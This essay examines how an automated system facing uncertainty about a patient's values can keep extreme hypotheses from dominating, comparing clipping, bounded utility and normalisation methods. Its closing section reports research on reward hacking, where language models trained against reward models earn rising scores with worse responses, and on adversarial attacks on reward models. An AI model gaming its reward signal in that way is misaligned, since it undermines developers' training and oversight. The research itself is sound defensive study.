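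Capping the average does not protect against extreme hypotheses. It reduces 1,992 to 100, but 100 is still higher than the 0 for transfusing. A saturating transform of the average never changes which option ranks highest, and a hard cap can change the ranking only by creating ties.

Capping each hypothesis's total limits its influence to its probability times $C$, but an improbable outcome can still supply that whole total. In the example, the recommendation would be the same even if bloodless treatment had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. Capping each outcome limits the influence of both improbable outcomes and improbable hypotheses. The discussion below uses this version unless otherwise noted.

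### What the cap erases

With transfusing as the reference outcome, clipping erased the advantage of bloodless treatment over the blood product under the extreme hypothesis. If bloodless treatment is the reference instead, the blood product has a value of −100,000 under that hypothesis and a full transfusion −1,000,000. Clipping at 100 turns both into −100, so a full transfusion no longer counts as a worse violation of Ana's commitment than the blood product, even though it is ten times worse under the hypothesis.

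When both options are clipped to −100 under the extreme hypothesis, the ordinary hypothesis alone determines which ranks higher, however improbable it is. Suppose that bloodless treatment proves impossible, and that on the ordinary hypothesis the full transfusion is worth 10 and the blood product 5. Even if the extreme hypothesis has a probability of 0.99, the transfusion scores 0.99 × (−100) + 0.01 × 10 = −98.9 and the blood product scores −98.95, so the system recommends the transfusion. The hyperbolic tangent gives the same result, and so does the arctangent unless the extreme hypothesis has a probability above about 0.993.

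When values are measured relative to the blood product, the three treatments have clipped values of −100, 0 and 100 on the extreme hypothesis, which is the right order. But clipping makes the two steps between them equal, although one was nine times the size of the other, and adding a fourth treatment could create ties again.

Clipping can also reverse preferences between gambles. A 10 per cent chance of 1,000 has an expected value of 100, which beats a sure 50. With values capped at 100, the gamble is worth 10, so the sure 50 is better. The hyperbolic tangent still ranks a sure 1,000 above a sure 50, but it values the gamble at 10 and the sure 50 at 46.2. The gamble is then worth taking only if the chance of winning exceeds 46 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the original values.

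With losses, the cap encourages risk-taking. Under the extreme hypothesis, 100 more days in hospital without blood is worth −100, while a 99 per cent chance of a transfusion has an expected value of −99 after clipping. A system certain of that hypothesis would choose the near-certain transfusion to spare Ana the 100 days.

Even if all the hypotheses agreed that the 10 per cent gamble was better, the clipped system would still choose the sure 50. Rejecting or rescaling hypotheses can't overrule a unanimous preference, because every positively weighted average of the original utilities also ranks the gamble higher. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that a similar problem arises when the cap applies to a total across people. Suppose that 100 patients can each have either a sure gain of 1 or a 60 per cent chance of 2, and that the same event decides all the gambles.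 The gamble has a higher expected value for every patient. But if the total is capped at 100, the sure gains score 100 and the gambles score 60, so the system picks the option that is worse for every patient.

Raising the cap makes these reversals rarer. *Against Expected Utility*, a LessWrong post, describes a utility function that levels off at around 1,000, so that saving 2,000 lives is worth only 0.001 per cent more than saving 1,000. An agent with this function would refuse a 99 per cent chance of saving 2,000 lives if it meant a 1 per cent risk of losing 1,000. The post concludes that a bound makes an agent ignore large rewards even when they are very likely. One commenter replied that the bound was much too low.

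But a higher cap also lets extreme hypotheses prevail at lower probabilities. With a cap of $C$, the extreme hypothesis about Ana prevails if its probability exceeds $10/(C+10)$. That threshold is 1 in 11 for a cap of 100, about 1 in 1,000 for a cap of 10,000, and about 1 in 100,000 for a cap of 1,000,000, which offers little protection. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum defence of bounded utility, makes the same point in general terms, arguing that a bound low enough to affect decisions looks like insensitivity to how much is at stake, while an enormous one makes no practical difference.

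### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Any rule for ranking risky options has to accept some result of this kind. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems well worth it. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than 1 chance in $10^{21}$ of getting $10^{50{,}000}$ years.

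Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has at least one of three unattractive properties:

- **Recklessness.** For any finite payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however tiny, some larger finite payoff with that tiny probability is better than the original payoff for sure.
- **Timidity.** However strictly we define a slight decrease in probability, there is some payoff for which a slight decrease is so bad that no finite increase in the payoff can make up for it.
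- **Non-transitivity.** Some option $A$ is better than $B$, and $B$ is better than $C$, but $A$ is not better than $C$.

The proof follows the devil's offers. If a theory isn't timid, some larger payoff always justifies the next slight fall in probability. A finite number of such steps can reduce the probability from 1 to any positive number. If the ranking is transitive, the last gamble must be better than the sure payoff at the start, so the theory is reckless.

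Under expected value theory, a theory is timid exactly when the value of finite payoffs has an upper limit, so clipping is timid. With a cap of 1,000 on the value of extra years, the dying person should accept the first three swaps and keep a 99.7 per cent chance of 1,000 years, which seems a sensible place to stop. But the person must refuse the fourth swap even if the devil offers a billion billion years instead of 10,000.

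A designer who clips has to clip every hypothesis. Beckstead and Thomas assume that someone's preferences under uncertainty about values follow expected utility theory, and that those preferences agree with the hypotheses about value whenever the hypotheses are unanimous. A theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility function is a sum of the hypotheses' utility functions, each with a positive weight. If one of them has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so a single reckless hypothesis with any probability above zero makes the person reckless unless it is clipped.

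*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that we don't have to choose among the three, because decision theory fails when values are huge and people can reasonably do without it, as they did for most of history. A doctor could set the theory aside in a strange case, but the designer of an automated system still has to specify what the system does when the theory no longer applies.

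### Whether value has an upper limit

Clipping would distort nothing if people's utilities levelled off at the cap. Some arguments for an upper limit start from the St Petersburg gamble, which gives a prize of $2^n$ units of utility with probability $1/2^n$ for each positive whole number $n$. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. An agent whose utilities have no upper limit prefers the gamble to any prize it could yield. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, given two independent gambles of this kind, the agent would swap the result of one for a chance at the other, whatever the result was, although the two gambles are equally good.

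Kosonen shows how to exploit such an agent. Suppose it holds a version of the gamble that pays one extra unit. Once it knows the result, it will always accept an offer to pay \$100 and exchange its winnings for a new St Petersburg gamble. It can foresee this, so it would pay \$50 beforehand to keep its gamble and receive no further offers, even though it could keep the gamble for nothing by refusing every offer. Kosonen also notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require utility to be bounded, although many philosophers find bounds hard to accept in ethics.

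*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* presents an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee, who constructs an infinite series of bets that each have positive expected value for an agent with unbounded utility but together guarantee a loss. A commenter objects that the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − … similarly seems to add up to plus or minus infinity depending on how one groups the terms, yet nobody concludes from this that there must be a largest number. The post relies more on its author's introspection. When he tries to imagine ever better utopias, the improvements seem to approach a limit.

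None of these arguments supports a low cap. Any finite cap avoids infinite expected values, even one of a trillion days, which is well above the stakes in the extreme hypothesis about Ana. To stop that hypothesis from dominating at a probability of 0.001, a designer needs a cap below about 10,000 days and has to justify it in some other way.

Other objections apply to any limit. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss that gives $10^{10}$ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If $10^{10}$ years is close enough to the limit, one extra second of misery on tails would outweigh raising the prize on heads to $10^{80}$ years. Kosonen describes the reverse case, in which a chance of one more lollipop outweighs an equal chance of a vast number of additional unhappy lives.

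In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a mechanism has a 10 per cent chance of being activated, and it saves 1,000 lives if it is. A redesign would save 10,000 lives instead, except in 1 per cent of activations, when it would save only 999. With values capped at 1,000 lives, the original design has an expected value of 100 and the redesign 99.999. The system therefore keeps the original, and gives up a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 9,000 more lives to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving one fewer.

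The most discussed objection is that capping total value makes present decisions depend on facts nobody can change. Kosonen compares two options whose results depend on whether humanity's past was good. Suppose a system applies the hyperbolic tangent, with a cap of 1,000, to the total number of happy lives in history. There is a 99 per cent chance that the past contained 5,000 happy lives and a 1 per cent chance that it contained none. One programme adds 1,000 lives if the past contained 5,000, and another adds 20 if it contained none. The first raises expected utility by only 0.08, because 5,000 past lives already bring the capped value close to 1,000. The second raises it by 0.2, so the system prefers a 1 per cent chance of adding 20 lives to a 99 per cent chance of adding 1,000.

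Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, answers that we can't fully trust the intuition behind this objection, which is that a distant gamble we can't affect should never change how we rank the options here. Russell shows that this is inconsistent with stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Let $W$ be a St Petersburg gamble for happy lives, and let $X$ and $Y$ be gambles with the same probabilities but one life fewer in each outcome. $X$ and $Y$ depend on $W$ and an extra coin toss. On heads, $X$ gives 1 life and $Y$ gives twice the result of $W$, minus 1, and on tails they swap. By stochastic dominance, $W$ is better than either of them, so if distant gambles never changed our rankings, two copies of $W$ would have to be better than $X$ and $Y$ together. But $X$ and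 $Y$ together always give exactly as many lives as two copies of $W$.

Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends a weaker principle, that events we can't affect are irrelevant if they are also statistically independent of our options. Russell's gambles don't meet this condition, so the contradiction disappears. But the weaker principle still leads to recklessness when combined with stochastic dominance. If there is enough independent uncertainty about the rest of the world, adding a long-shot gamble to it can give a higher chance of reaching any given level of value than adding a safe option. Wilkinson acknowledges that the same premises imply almost everything in expected value theory, so anyone who accepts them must give up nearly all aversion to risk.

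A system that clips values relative to a reference outcome can take the present situation as the reference, so that past events do not count towards the cap. But *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain*, a LessWrong post, raises the worry that such an agent would buy lottery tickets one at a time and then sell them all, ending up where it started. At some prices it would end up worse off. Suppose the cap is 100 and each ticket has a 10 per cent chance of paying 100, with one draw deciding them all. Judged on its own, each ticket is worth buying for 9. After buying ten, the agent has spent 90 and holds a 10 per cent chance of 1,000, which is worth only 10 under the cap. It will then sell all ten for 20, losing 70 overall whatever the draw. Keeping the same reference outcome throughout would prevent this, but past gains would then count towards the cap again.

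Russell describes another option, which is to limit the value of nearby events and the value of distant events separately and then add the two. Distant events then make no difference to choices here. The drawback is that no improvement in one place can make up for a large enough loss in the other.

The same idea applies to different parts of Ana's life. If the cap applies to the whole outcome and bloodless treatment is the reference, a transfusion scores −100 under the extreme hypothesis, and 50 further days in hospital don't lower the score. With separate caps for blood and time in hospital, the total falls to −150, so the extra days still count.

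### Clipping compared with rejecting

If the cap applies to whole outcomes, clipping preserves the direction of an extreme preference, so enough refusals can still change the recommendation, which they never can under a hard limit. This holds even when avoiding blood means a much longer hospital stay. Suppose six refusals have raised the probability of the extreme hypothesis about Ana to 0.73, and bloodless treatment would keep her in hospital for another 150 days. On the extreme hypothesis, the value of bloodless treatment is 999,850, which a cap of 100 reduces to 100. On the ordinary hypothesis, it is −160, which becomes −100. The expected advantage is 46, so the system still recommends bloodless treatment. If avoiding blood and time in hospital are capped separately, avoiding blood counts for at most 100 days. With a higher cap on time in hospital, the 150 days outweigh it even if the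 system is certain of the extreme hypothesis.

Clipping gets the size of the preference wrong. At a probability of 0.05, the expected advantage of bloodless treatment is 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −4.5 days, so the system recommends the transfusion. If Ana really would give up a million days, and a day is worth the same to her on both hypotheses, the correct figure is about +50,000. A designer who doubts the million can add hypotheses on which avoiding blood is worth 1,000 or 10,000 days and use her choices to distinguish between them. With the cap in place, the system treats all of these values as 100 days.

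## Rescaling hypotheses to a common unit

Clipping at 100 makes a preference worth 1,000 days look the same as one worth 1,000,000. Rescaling avoids this because it multiplies all of a hypothesis's utilities, and therefore the expected value of every gamble, by the same positive constant. A 10 per cent chance of 1,000 is still worth twice as much as a sure 50 after rescaling, whereas clipping makes it worth less.

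Under the extreme hypothesis, Ana would give up a million days to avoid blood, both before and after rescaling. Rescaling drops the assumption that a day matters equally to her under both hypotheses. If we rescale each hypothesis's range to 1, a day is worth 0.1 under the ordinary hypothesis and 0.000001 under the extreme one.

We can't tell from preferences alone whether this is a mistake. Narens and Luce (1983) quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who made the same point about comparisons between people. He wrote that if one mind's susceptibility were "a thousand times greater" than another's in all directions, nobody could ever discover the difference.

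### Measuring the spread

To rescale a hypothesis, the designer divides its utilities by some measure of their spread, $S_h$. Let $w(o)$ be the weight of option $o$, with the weights adding up to 1, and let $m_h$ be the weighted mean of the utilities. The main candidates are:

- range: $S_h=\max_o u_h(o)-\min_o u_h(o)$
- max-mean: $S_h=\max_o u_h(o)-m_h$
- variance: $S_h=\sqrt{\sum_o w(o)\,(u_h(o)-m_h)^2}$, the standard deviation, which makes every variance equal to 1
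- mean difference: $S_h=\sum_o\sum_{o'}w(o)\,w(o')\,|u_h(o)-u_h(o')|$

*Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, another of Armstrong's posts, interprets most of these as the most an agent would give up to change how a decision is made. The range is what the agent would give up to take control from an enemy who would choose the worst option. Max-mean is what it would give up to take control from someone who chooses at random. The mean difference is what it would give up, on average, to get the better of two options drawn at random. The variance has no such interpretation because it depends on squared utilities.

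For Ana, the choice of method can matter very little. Suppose the ordinary hypothesis assigns values of 10, 5 and 0 to the full transfusion, the blood product and bloodless treatment, while the extreme hypothesis assigns them 0, 900,000 and 1,000,000. The table shows how probable the extreme hypothesis must be to change the recommendation when the three options have equal weights.

| Method | From transfusion to blood product | From blood product to bloodless |
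|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 0.0006% | 0.005% |
| Range | 36% | 83% |
| Max-mean | 29% | 79% |
| Variance | 38% | 85% |
| Mean difference | 36% | 83% |

The methods agree completely when two utility functions contain the same values in a different order. Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, gives an example with five options, to which both functions assign the values −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. He argues that we can then treat the agent as having a single utility function and being unsure which option leads to which result. That is ordinary factual uncertainty, so averaging is appropriate. A commenter suspected that the argument reached its conclusion without enough support, and it does seem to assume that 3.5 means the same on both functions, which is the comparison in dispute.

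### Equal say

The methods give very different results when the hypotheses distribute their values differently. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) choose between the methods using a principle of equal say, according to which equally probable moral theories should have equal influence over decisions.

They show how easily an arbitrary unit can violate this principle. Average utilitarianism judges a population by its average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism by the sum. If we assume the two theories agree about the stakes in a world with one person, total utilitarianism determines almost every real decision about population size, because its stakes grow with the number of people. If we assume they agree about a world of $10^{100}$ people, average utilitarianism determines almost all of them. In both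 cases, the probabilities we assign to the theories hardly matter.

Max-mean fails on simple examples. Suppose a theory gives 99 options a value of 0 and one option a value of −100. Its best options are 1 above the mean. If we reverse the signs, so that the odd option is worth +100, the best option is 99 above the mean. Max-mean therefore magnifies the original theory 99 times as much as the reversed one.

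The argument against the range method uses the example of Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent confident in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. Her utilitarianism puts an upper limit on value at ten billion happy lives and a lower limit at ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. The range method treats the lie as being as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. It therefore requires Sophie to tell the truth, and would do so even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001 per cent.

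The range method favours absolutism because that theory puts nearly every option at one of two extremes. Suppose one hypothesis puts half the options at 0 and half at 1, while another puts 98 per cent at 0, 1 per cent at 1 and 1 per cent at −1. The range method gives both a range of 1. Variance normalisation gives the first a range of 2 and the second a range of about 14, so an ordinary disagreement no longer counts as much as a rare catastrophe. The extreme hypothesis about Ana has roughly the two-level shape that the range method favours, since it puts the full transfusion far below both the blood product and bloodless treatment.

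MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also offer two formal arguments for variance. The first starts from the fact that a theory has no influence if it gives every option the same value. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point whose coordinates are the two values, and the theories without influence form a diagonal line. A theory that values the options at −4 and 1 is about 3.5 from this line, and one that values them at 3 and 4 is about 0.7 from it. If equal influence means equal distance from the line, and we use straight-line distance, we have to give all theories the same variance. The same holds for more than two options. But measuring distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate would support the range method instead, and MacAskill et al. concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure.

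The second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we raise the probability of one theory by a tiny amount. The chance that this changes the choice between two options is proportional to the gap between them on that theory. If equal say means an equal chance of changing the choice, the mean-difference method is correct. But a change also matters more, according to the theory, when the gap is larger. Multiplying the chance of a change by its benefit gives the square of the gap, and the average squared gap between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance.

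Only variance has support from both arguments, and MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively prefer it for that reason. However, the second argument assumes near-total ignorance about what the other theories favour. A system that has studied Ana for months knows a lot about what its other hypotheses favour, so the argument supports variance less strongly in that case.

### Formal properties of the methods

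Armstrong worked on the same problem with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord but emphasised different properties. His *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* checks which methods have four of them:

| Property | Range | Max-mean | Variance | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing all of a hypothesis's preferences leaves its scale unchanged | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Listing an identical option twice changes nothing | yes | no | no | no |
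| An irrelevant observation changes nothing, if it is the only one possible at that point | yes | yes | yes | no |
| An irrelevant observation changes nothing, even if others are possible | yes | yes | no | no |

Only the range method has all four. Under variance normalisation, duplicate options can change the recommendation. Suppose the hospital stocks eight identical brands of the blood product and the system lists each as a separate option. The extreme hypothesis then needs a probability of 41 per cent, rather than 38, to change the recommendation from transfusion to the blood product. If its probability is 40 per cent, the system recommends the blood product for Ana when it is listed once and a transfusion when all eight brands are listed. A designer can prevent this by making the eight brands share one option's weight.

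Irrelevant observations are harder to deal with. Suppose the system will face a decision about either blood or diet, and Ana cares only about blood on one hypothesis and only about diet on the other. The consent form for blood may arrive in blue or black ink. A policy must then specify what to do for each colour, and in a randomly chosen policy the good and bad choices partly cancel out. The standard deviation on the blood hypothesis falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so variance normalisation increases that hypothesis's influence by 41 per cent. The range doesn't change, because the best policy makes the best choice for either colour. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong calls this kind of failure a big worry because it prevents a designer from ignoring irrelevant facts.

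With any of these methods, though, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the doctors could also stop treating Ana altogether, which is 10,000 days worse than bloodless treatment on both hypotheses. This increases the range of the ordinary hypothesis from 10 to 10,010 days, so the rescaled gap between transfusion and bloodless treatment shrinks to about 0.001 on that hypothesis, while it is still 1 on the extreme one. The extreme hypothesis now determines the choice if its probability is above about 1 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 2. Variance normalisation with equal weights gives almost the same result. It would do better if the terrible option had a very small weight, but the designer would have to justify that weight.

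### One decision or all decisions

So far the examples have rescaled the hypotheses separately for each decision, which MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call narrow normalisation. With only two options, every narrow method gives each hypothesis the same gap, so the choice depends only on whether the hypotheses favouring one option are more probable than those favouring the other. This can make the advice go round in a circle. Suppose that Ana needs rehabilitation, and that the system has three hypotheses about what three clinics are worth to her:

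| | Hypothesis 1 (40%) | Hypothesis 2 (30%) | Hypothesis 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Clinic B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Clinic C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only A and B have places, the system recommends B, which is better under hypotheses with a combined probability of 70 per cent. Between B and C, it recommends C, also with 70 per cent. Between C and A, it recommends A, with 60 per cent.

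Broad normalisation avoids the circle by giving each hypothesis a single constant for all decisions, based on its average range or variance across the decisions that might arise. It also lets some decisions matter more than others on the same hypothesis. Suppose the system will make 1,000 two-way decisions for Ana, only one of which involves blood. On the ordinary hypothesis, every decision has stakes of 10. On the extreme hypothesis, the blood decision has stakes of 1,000,000 and the others have stakes of 10.

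The average range is then 10 on the ordinary hypothesis and about 1,010 on the extreme one. Dividing by these averages gives the blood decision stakes of 1 and 990 respectively, so the extreme hypothesis prevails there at any probability above about 1 in 1,000. In other decisions, it would need a probability of about 99 per cent to prevail. Variance normalisation penalises a hypothesis more heavily for concentrating its stakes in one decision, which raises the threshold in the blood decision to about 3 per cent. Broad normalisation therefore protects against extreme stakes much less than narrow normalisation, whose threshold is 50 per cent.

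It is also harder to apply, because the designer has to know how likely every decision is. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend using the probabilities the decision-maker had before seeing any evidence, so that the scale doesn't change as the decision-maker learns. They accept that people will often be unable to do the calculation, but reply that they aim to say what makes a choice correct rather than to provide a procedure, which a designer needs. Baker notes that, in *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to normalise over the options available in a single decision.

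### Hypotheses with almost nothing at stake

Shrinking large stakes to a common size means enlarging small ones. Suppose that the system is choosing between two painkillers for Ana. With a probability of 0.6, she cares only about the taste, and the first is better by 0.01, or about a quarter of an hour at home. With a probability of 0.4, she hates the drowsiness that the first one causes, and the second is better by 10. Plain averaging favours the second painkiller:

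$$0.4\times10-0.6\times0.01=3.994$$

Narrow normalisation rescales both gaps to 1. The first painkiller then wins by 0.6 to 0.4, so the system accepts a 40 per cent chance of serious harm for a slightly better taste.

A hypothesis's influence also jumps as soon as the spread rises above zero. If two options are exactly equal on some hypothesis, the spread is zero and dividing by it is impossible, so the usual rule leaves the utilities unchanged and the hypothesis has no influence. If the options differ by a billionth of a day, the hypothesis has as much influence as any equally probable rival, so a rounding error could decide the treatment.

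If there is a common unit, a designer can avoid inflating trivial hypotheses by only shrinking ranges, never stretching them. With a limit of 100 days, the system would reduce any range above 100 to 100 and leave smaller ranges alone. The painkiller example would then give the same result as plain averaging. The extreme hypothesis about Ana would value the transfusion, the blood product and bloodless treatment at 0, 90 and 100, so it would have no more influence than under clipping but would still distinguish between the last two. If the designer applied the limit separately to each decision, advice could still go round in a circle, as it would for the three clinics if all their values were multiplied by 1,000.

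### Baker's objection

Baker accepts that normalisation stops improbable theories from dominating, but thinks this benefit isn't worth making decisions insensitive to what is at stake. He imagines somebody who is equally confident in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to people in poverty and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion that is based on the film *The Big Lebowski* and teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should give much more of their time and money to helping others than to bowling and drinking White Russians, but normalisation gives the two outlooks equal weight.

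The opposite danger comes from what Baker calls amplifications. An amplified copy of a moral theory gives the same verdicts for the same reasons, but everything matters $k$ times as much. Under plain averaging, a sufficiently amplified copy dominates however improbable it is. The usual ways of comparing theories can't rule it out, because it is as simple as the original and explains as much. Baker argues that we also can't claim to know that every amplification above some threshold is false, since we would have made the same judgement about one just below the threshold.

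The same problem arises for Ana if we add an amplified copy of the ordinary hypothesis. Suppose that we multiply its utilities by 100,000 and divide its reliability parameter by 100,000, so that it predicts the same behaviour. If the copy and the extreme hypothesis each have a probability of 0.001, the expected advantage of bloodless treatment is

$$0.001\times1{,}000{,}000-0.001\times1{,}000{,}000-0.998\times10=-9.98$$

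Without the copy, it was 990.01. The recommendation has changed even though the system has learned nothing about what Ana prefers. Under rescaling, the copy becomes identical to the original, and the two together outweigh the extreme hypothesis by 0.999 to 0.001.

Baker doubts that any method based on expected value can respond to stakes without letting them dominate. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider the related objection that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so a theory with low stakes should count for less. They disagree with each other about whether giving theories equal say reveals how the theories really compare. But they think it can be useful if theories have no common scale, or if we decide to override the true scale to avoid fanaticism.

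The best reply to Baker relies on the first of those possibilities. We judge that Singer's view has higher stakes than Dudeism because we can compare a child's death with a missed evening of bowling. When we can make such a comparison, we should use it to set the unit, and normalising would discard it. The painkiller example also has a common unit, because its values are in days. But an amplified copy of Ana's utilities represents the same preferences as the original, so if no comparison supplies a unit, removing the difference in scale loses no information about her. Baker's objection therefore works against rescaling every hypothesis to prevent fanaticism, but not against rescaling as a fallback when hypotheses share no unit.

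### Dividing by the best achievable value

In *Pascal's mugging in reward learning*, Armstrong suggests another constant to stop a system from operating on people for a huge reward. The designer would divide each reward function by $V^*$, the expected value the system would achieve if it pursued that function perfectly. Every reward function would then have a best achievable value of 1.

Unlike the range, $V^*$ depends on which outcome is set to zero. If transfusion is the reference outcome, the ordinary hypothesis values it at 0 and bloodless treatment at −10, so $V^*$, the best achievable value, is 0 and can't be used as a divisor. The designer can solve this by dividing by the improvement over some default, but then has to choose the default.

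Armstrong himself isn't sure that normalising once at the start would always work, but updating the normalisation along the way would make the system inconsistent. Suppose one hypothesis, with probability 0.6, is that Ana most wants to walk again, and another, with probability 0.4, is that she most wants to go home early. At the start, the best achievable values are 100 on the first and 10 on the second. A scan then shows that further therapy can add only 1 on the first hypothesis and would lose her all 10 on the second. On the original scale, therapy scores $0.6\times1/100=0.006$ and going home scores $0.4\times10/10=0.4$. If the system updates $V^*$ to 1 for the first hypothesis, therapy scores 0.6 and becomes the preferred option.

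Before the scan, the system would have wanted to commit to sending Ana home if the result was bad, and even to give something up to stop its later self from choosing therapy. Keeping the original constants avoids this. But if a new treatment later made much larger gains possible on one hypothesis, the rescaled stakes on that hypothesis could exceed 1 by any amount, so the rescaling would no longer protect against large stakes.

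### Equating the value of a dollar

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed giving one dollar the same value on every theory. This method uses small trade-offs that people really make, whereas the range method relies on the best and worst possible outcomes, most of which will never happen. Armstrong objected that the value of one more dollar reflects only local properties of a utility function, so two very similar functions could get very different weights. The commenter replied that most decisions are local too.

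The proposal works poorly for theories on which money hardly matters. Dividing by the tiny value of a dollar makes the value of everything else enormous. The commenter suggested replacing the dollar with a broad basket, such as a small slice of everything one owns, because there are few theories on which none of it matters.

The commenter later noticed a sign error in the original reasoning and then found a second problem. Suppose two theories have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the value of spending on each grows with the logarithm of the amount. If both start with the same scale, the first gets 60 per cent of the budget. An extra dollar is then worth less on the first theory than on the second, so setting the two values equal increases the first theory's scale. Repeating this step raises its share to 69 per cent, then 77, then 84, and eventually towards 100. The commenter concluded that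 the method was unsuitable for moral uncertainty but still seemed sane for value learning.

The example of Ana already uses a version of this method, with a day in hospital as the unit instead of a dollar. That is why the extreme hypothesis has stakes of 1,000,000. Fixing a unit makes the stakes comparable but does not reduce them, so a designer who trusts the unit and still wants protection from extreme stakes has to add a limit.

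### Rescaling different people

The same formulas apply when a system combines several people's preferences, but the reasons for using them are different. A utility monster, in philosophy, is someone whose preferences are so strong that they outweigh everyone else's. Suppose Ana and another patient, Ben, repeatedly need the same surgical team, and the hospital knows that each conflict has stakes of 1,000,000 for her and 10 for him. If the system adds up their utilities, Ben never gets the team. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that one might find this unfair and scale down Ana's utilities even while accepting that her preferences are that strong.

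At most one of two competing hypotheses about Ana is true, and giving a false one too little influence wrongs nobody. A designer therefore can't justify treating the hypotheses equally by appealing to fairness between Ana and Ben. The risk is that the extreme hypothesis is true and rescaling makes the system neglect Ana.

People can also misrepresent their preferences. Rescaling stops them from gaining by multiplying all their utilities by a million, but they can still gain by claiming that every option except their favourite is terrible. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* regards some incentive to lie as unavoidable in bargaining. *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* sets extortion aside for a single uncertain agent, because such an agent could only extort itself.

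A system that serves many patients has to solve both problems, and rescaling between patients doesn't solve the problem within each patient. Suppose the extreme hypothesis about Ana has a probability of 0.001. Plain averaging gives bloodless treatment an advantage of 990 for her. If the system then rescales her utilities against Ben's, she gets the same influence as Ben, but the system uses her influence to favor a treatment she almost certainly doesn't want.

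## Outliers in the reward models of language models

Developers of language models often clip or rescale their reward models' scores, and several teams have measured the effects. How far those results apply to hypotheses about human values depends on the kind of outlier. An outlier may be a response with an abnormal score, a comparison label that contradicts the reward model's scores, or a rater who regularly disagrees with most others.

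An abnormal score is weak evidence of how much anyone cares, since people can agree almost unanimously about a spelling mistake without caring much. The scored response may also be of a kind that no rater saw. Unlike scores, labels and raters involve a person's actual choices, so a label that fits badly or a rater who often dissents may express a sincere preference, and occasionally an extreme one. But a single label shows only which response the person chose.

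### Clipping and rescaling the scores

Training a language model to maximise a reward model's scores is a search for high scores, including mistaken ones. In reward hacking, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes by training a language model to write responses that one reward model scored above average and another scored very low. These attacks succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against leading reward models. Some of the high-scoring responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

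Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared ways of treating a reward model's scores in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025, since revised). They first fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on good responses. They trained a reward model on comparisons from about 33,000 examples in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and it picked the better response in about 70 per cent of test pairs. They then trained the language model against the reward model for one pass through the data, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

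The table gives the results on two benchmarks. The win rate, corrected for length, is the share of cases in which another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. MT-bench scores the quality of conversation. In the formulas, $r$ is the original score, $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid.

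| Treatment | Reward used in training | Win rate (%) | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | no training | 50.00 | 4.6 |
| None | $r$ | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| Moving clip | $r$, limited to between $\mu-s$ and $\mu+s$ | 0.00 | 1.3 |
| Standardising | $(r-\mu)/s$ | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Min-max rescaling | $(r-r_{min})/(r_{max}-r_{min})$ | 66.98 | 4.9 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\ln\sigma(r-r_{85})$ | 47.56 | 4.8 |
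| Centred sigmoid | average of $\sigma(r-r_{ref})$ | 70.81 | 5.1 |

The centred sigmoid compares each response's score with $r_{ref}$, the scores of the starting model's responses to the same prompt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new response is better. A response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores 3 points higher gets 0.95. Another 7 points add less than 0.05, so a response gains little from an extreme score. The log-sigmoid, which uses the 85th percentile of the reference scores, also levels off at high scores but puts no lower limit on the reward.

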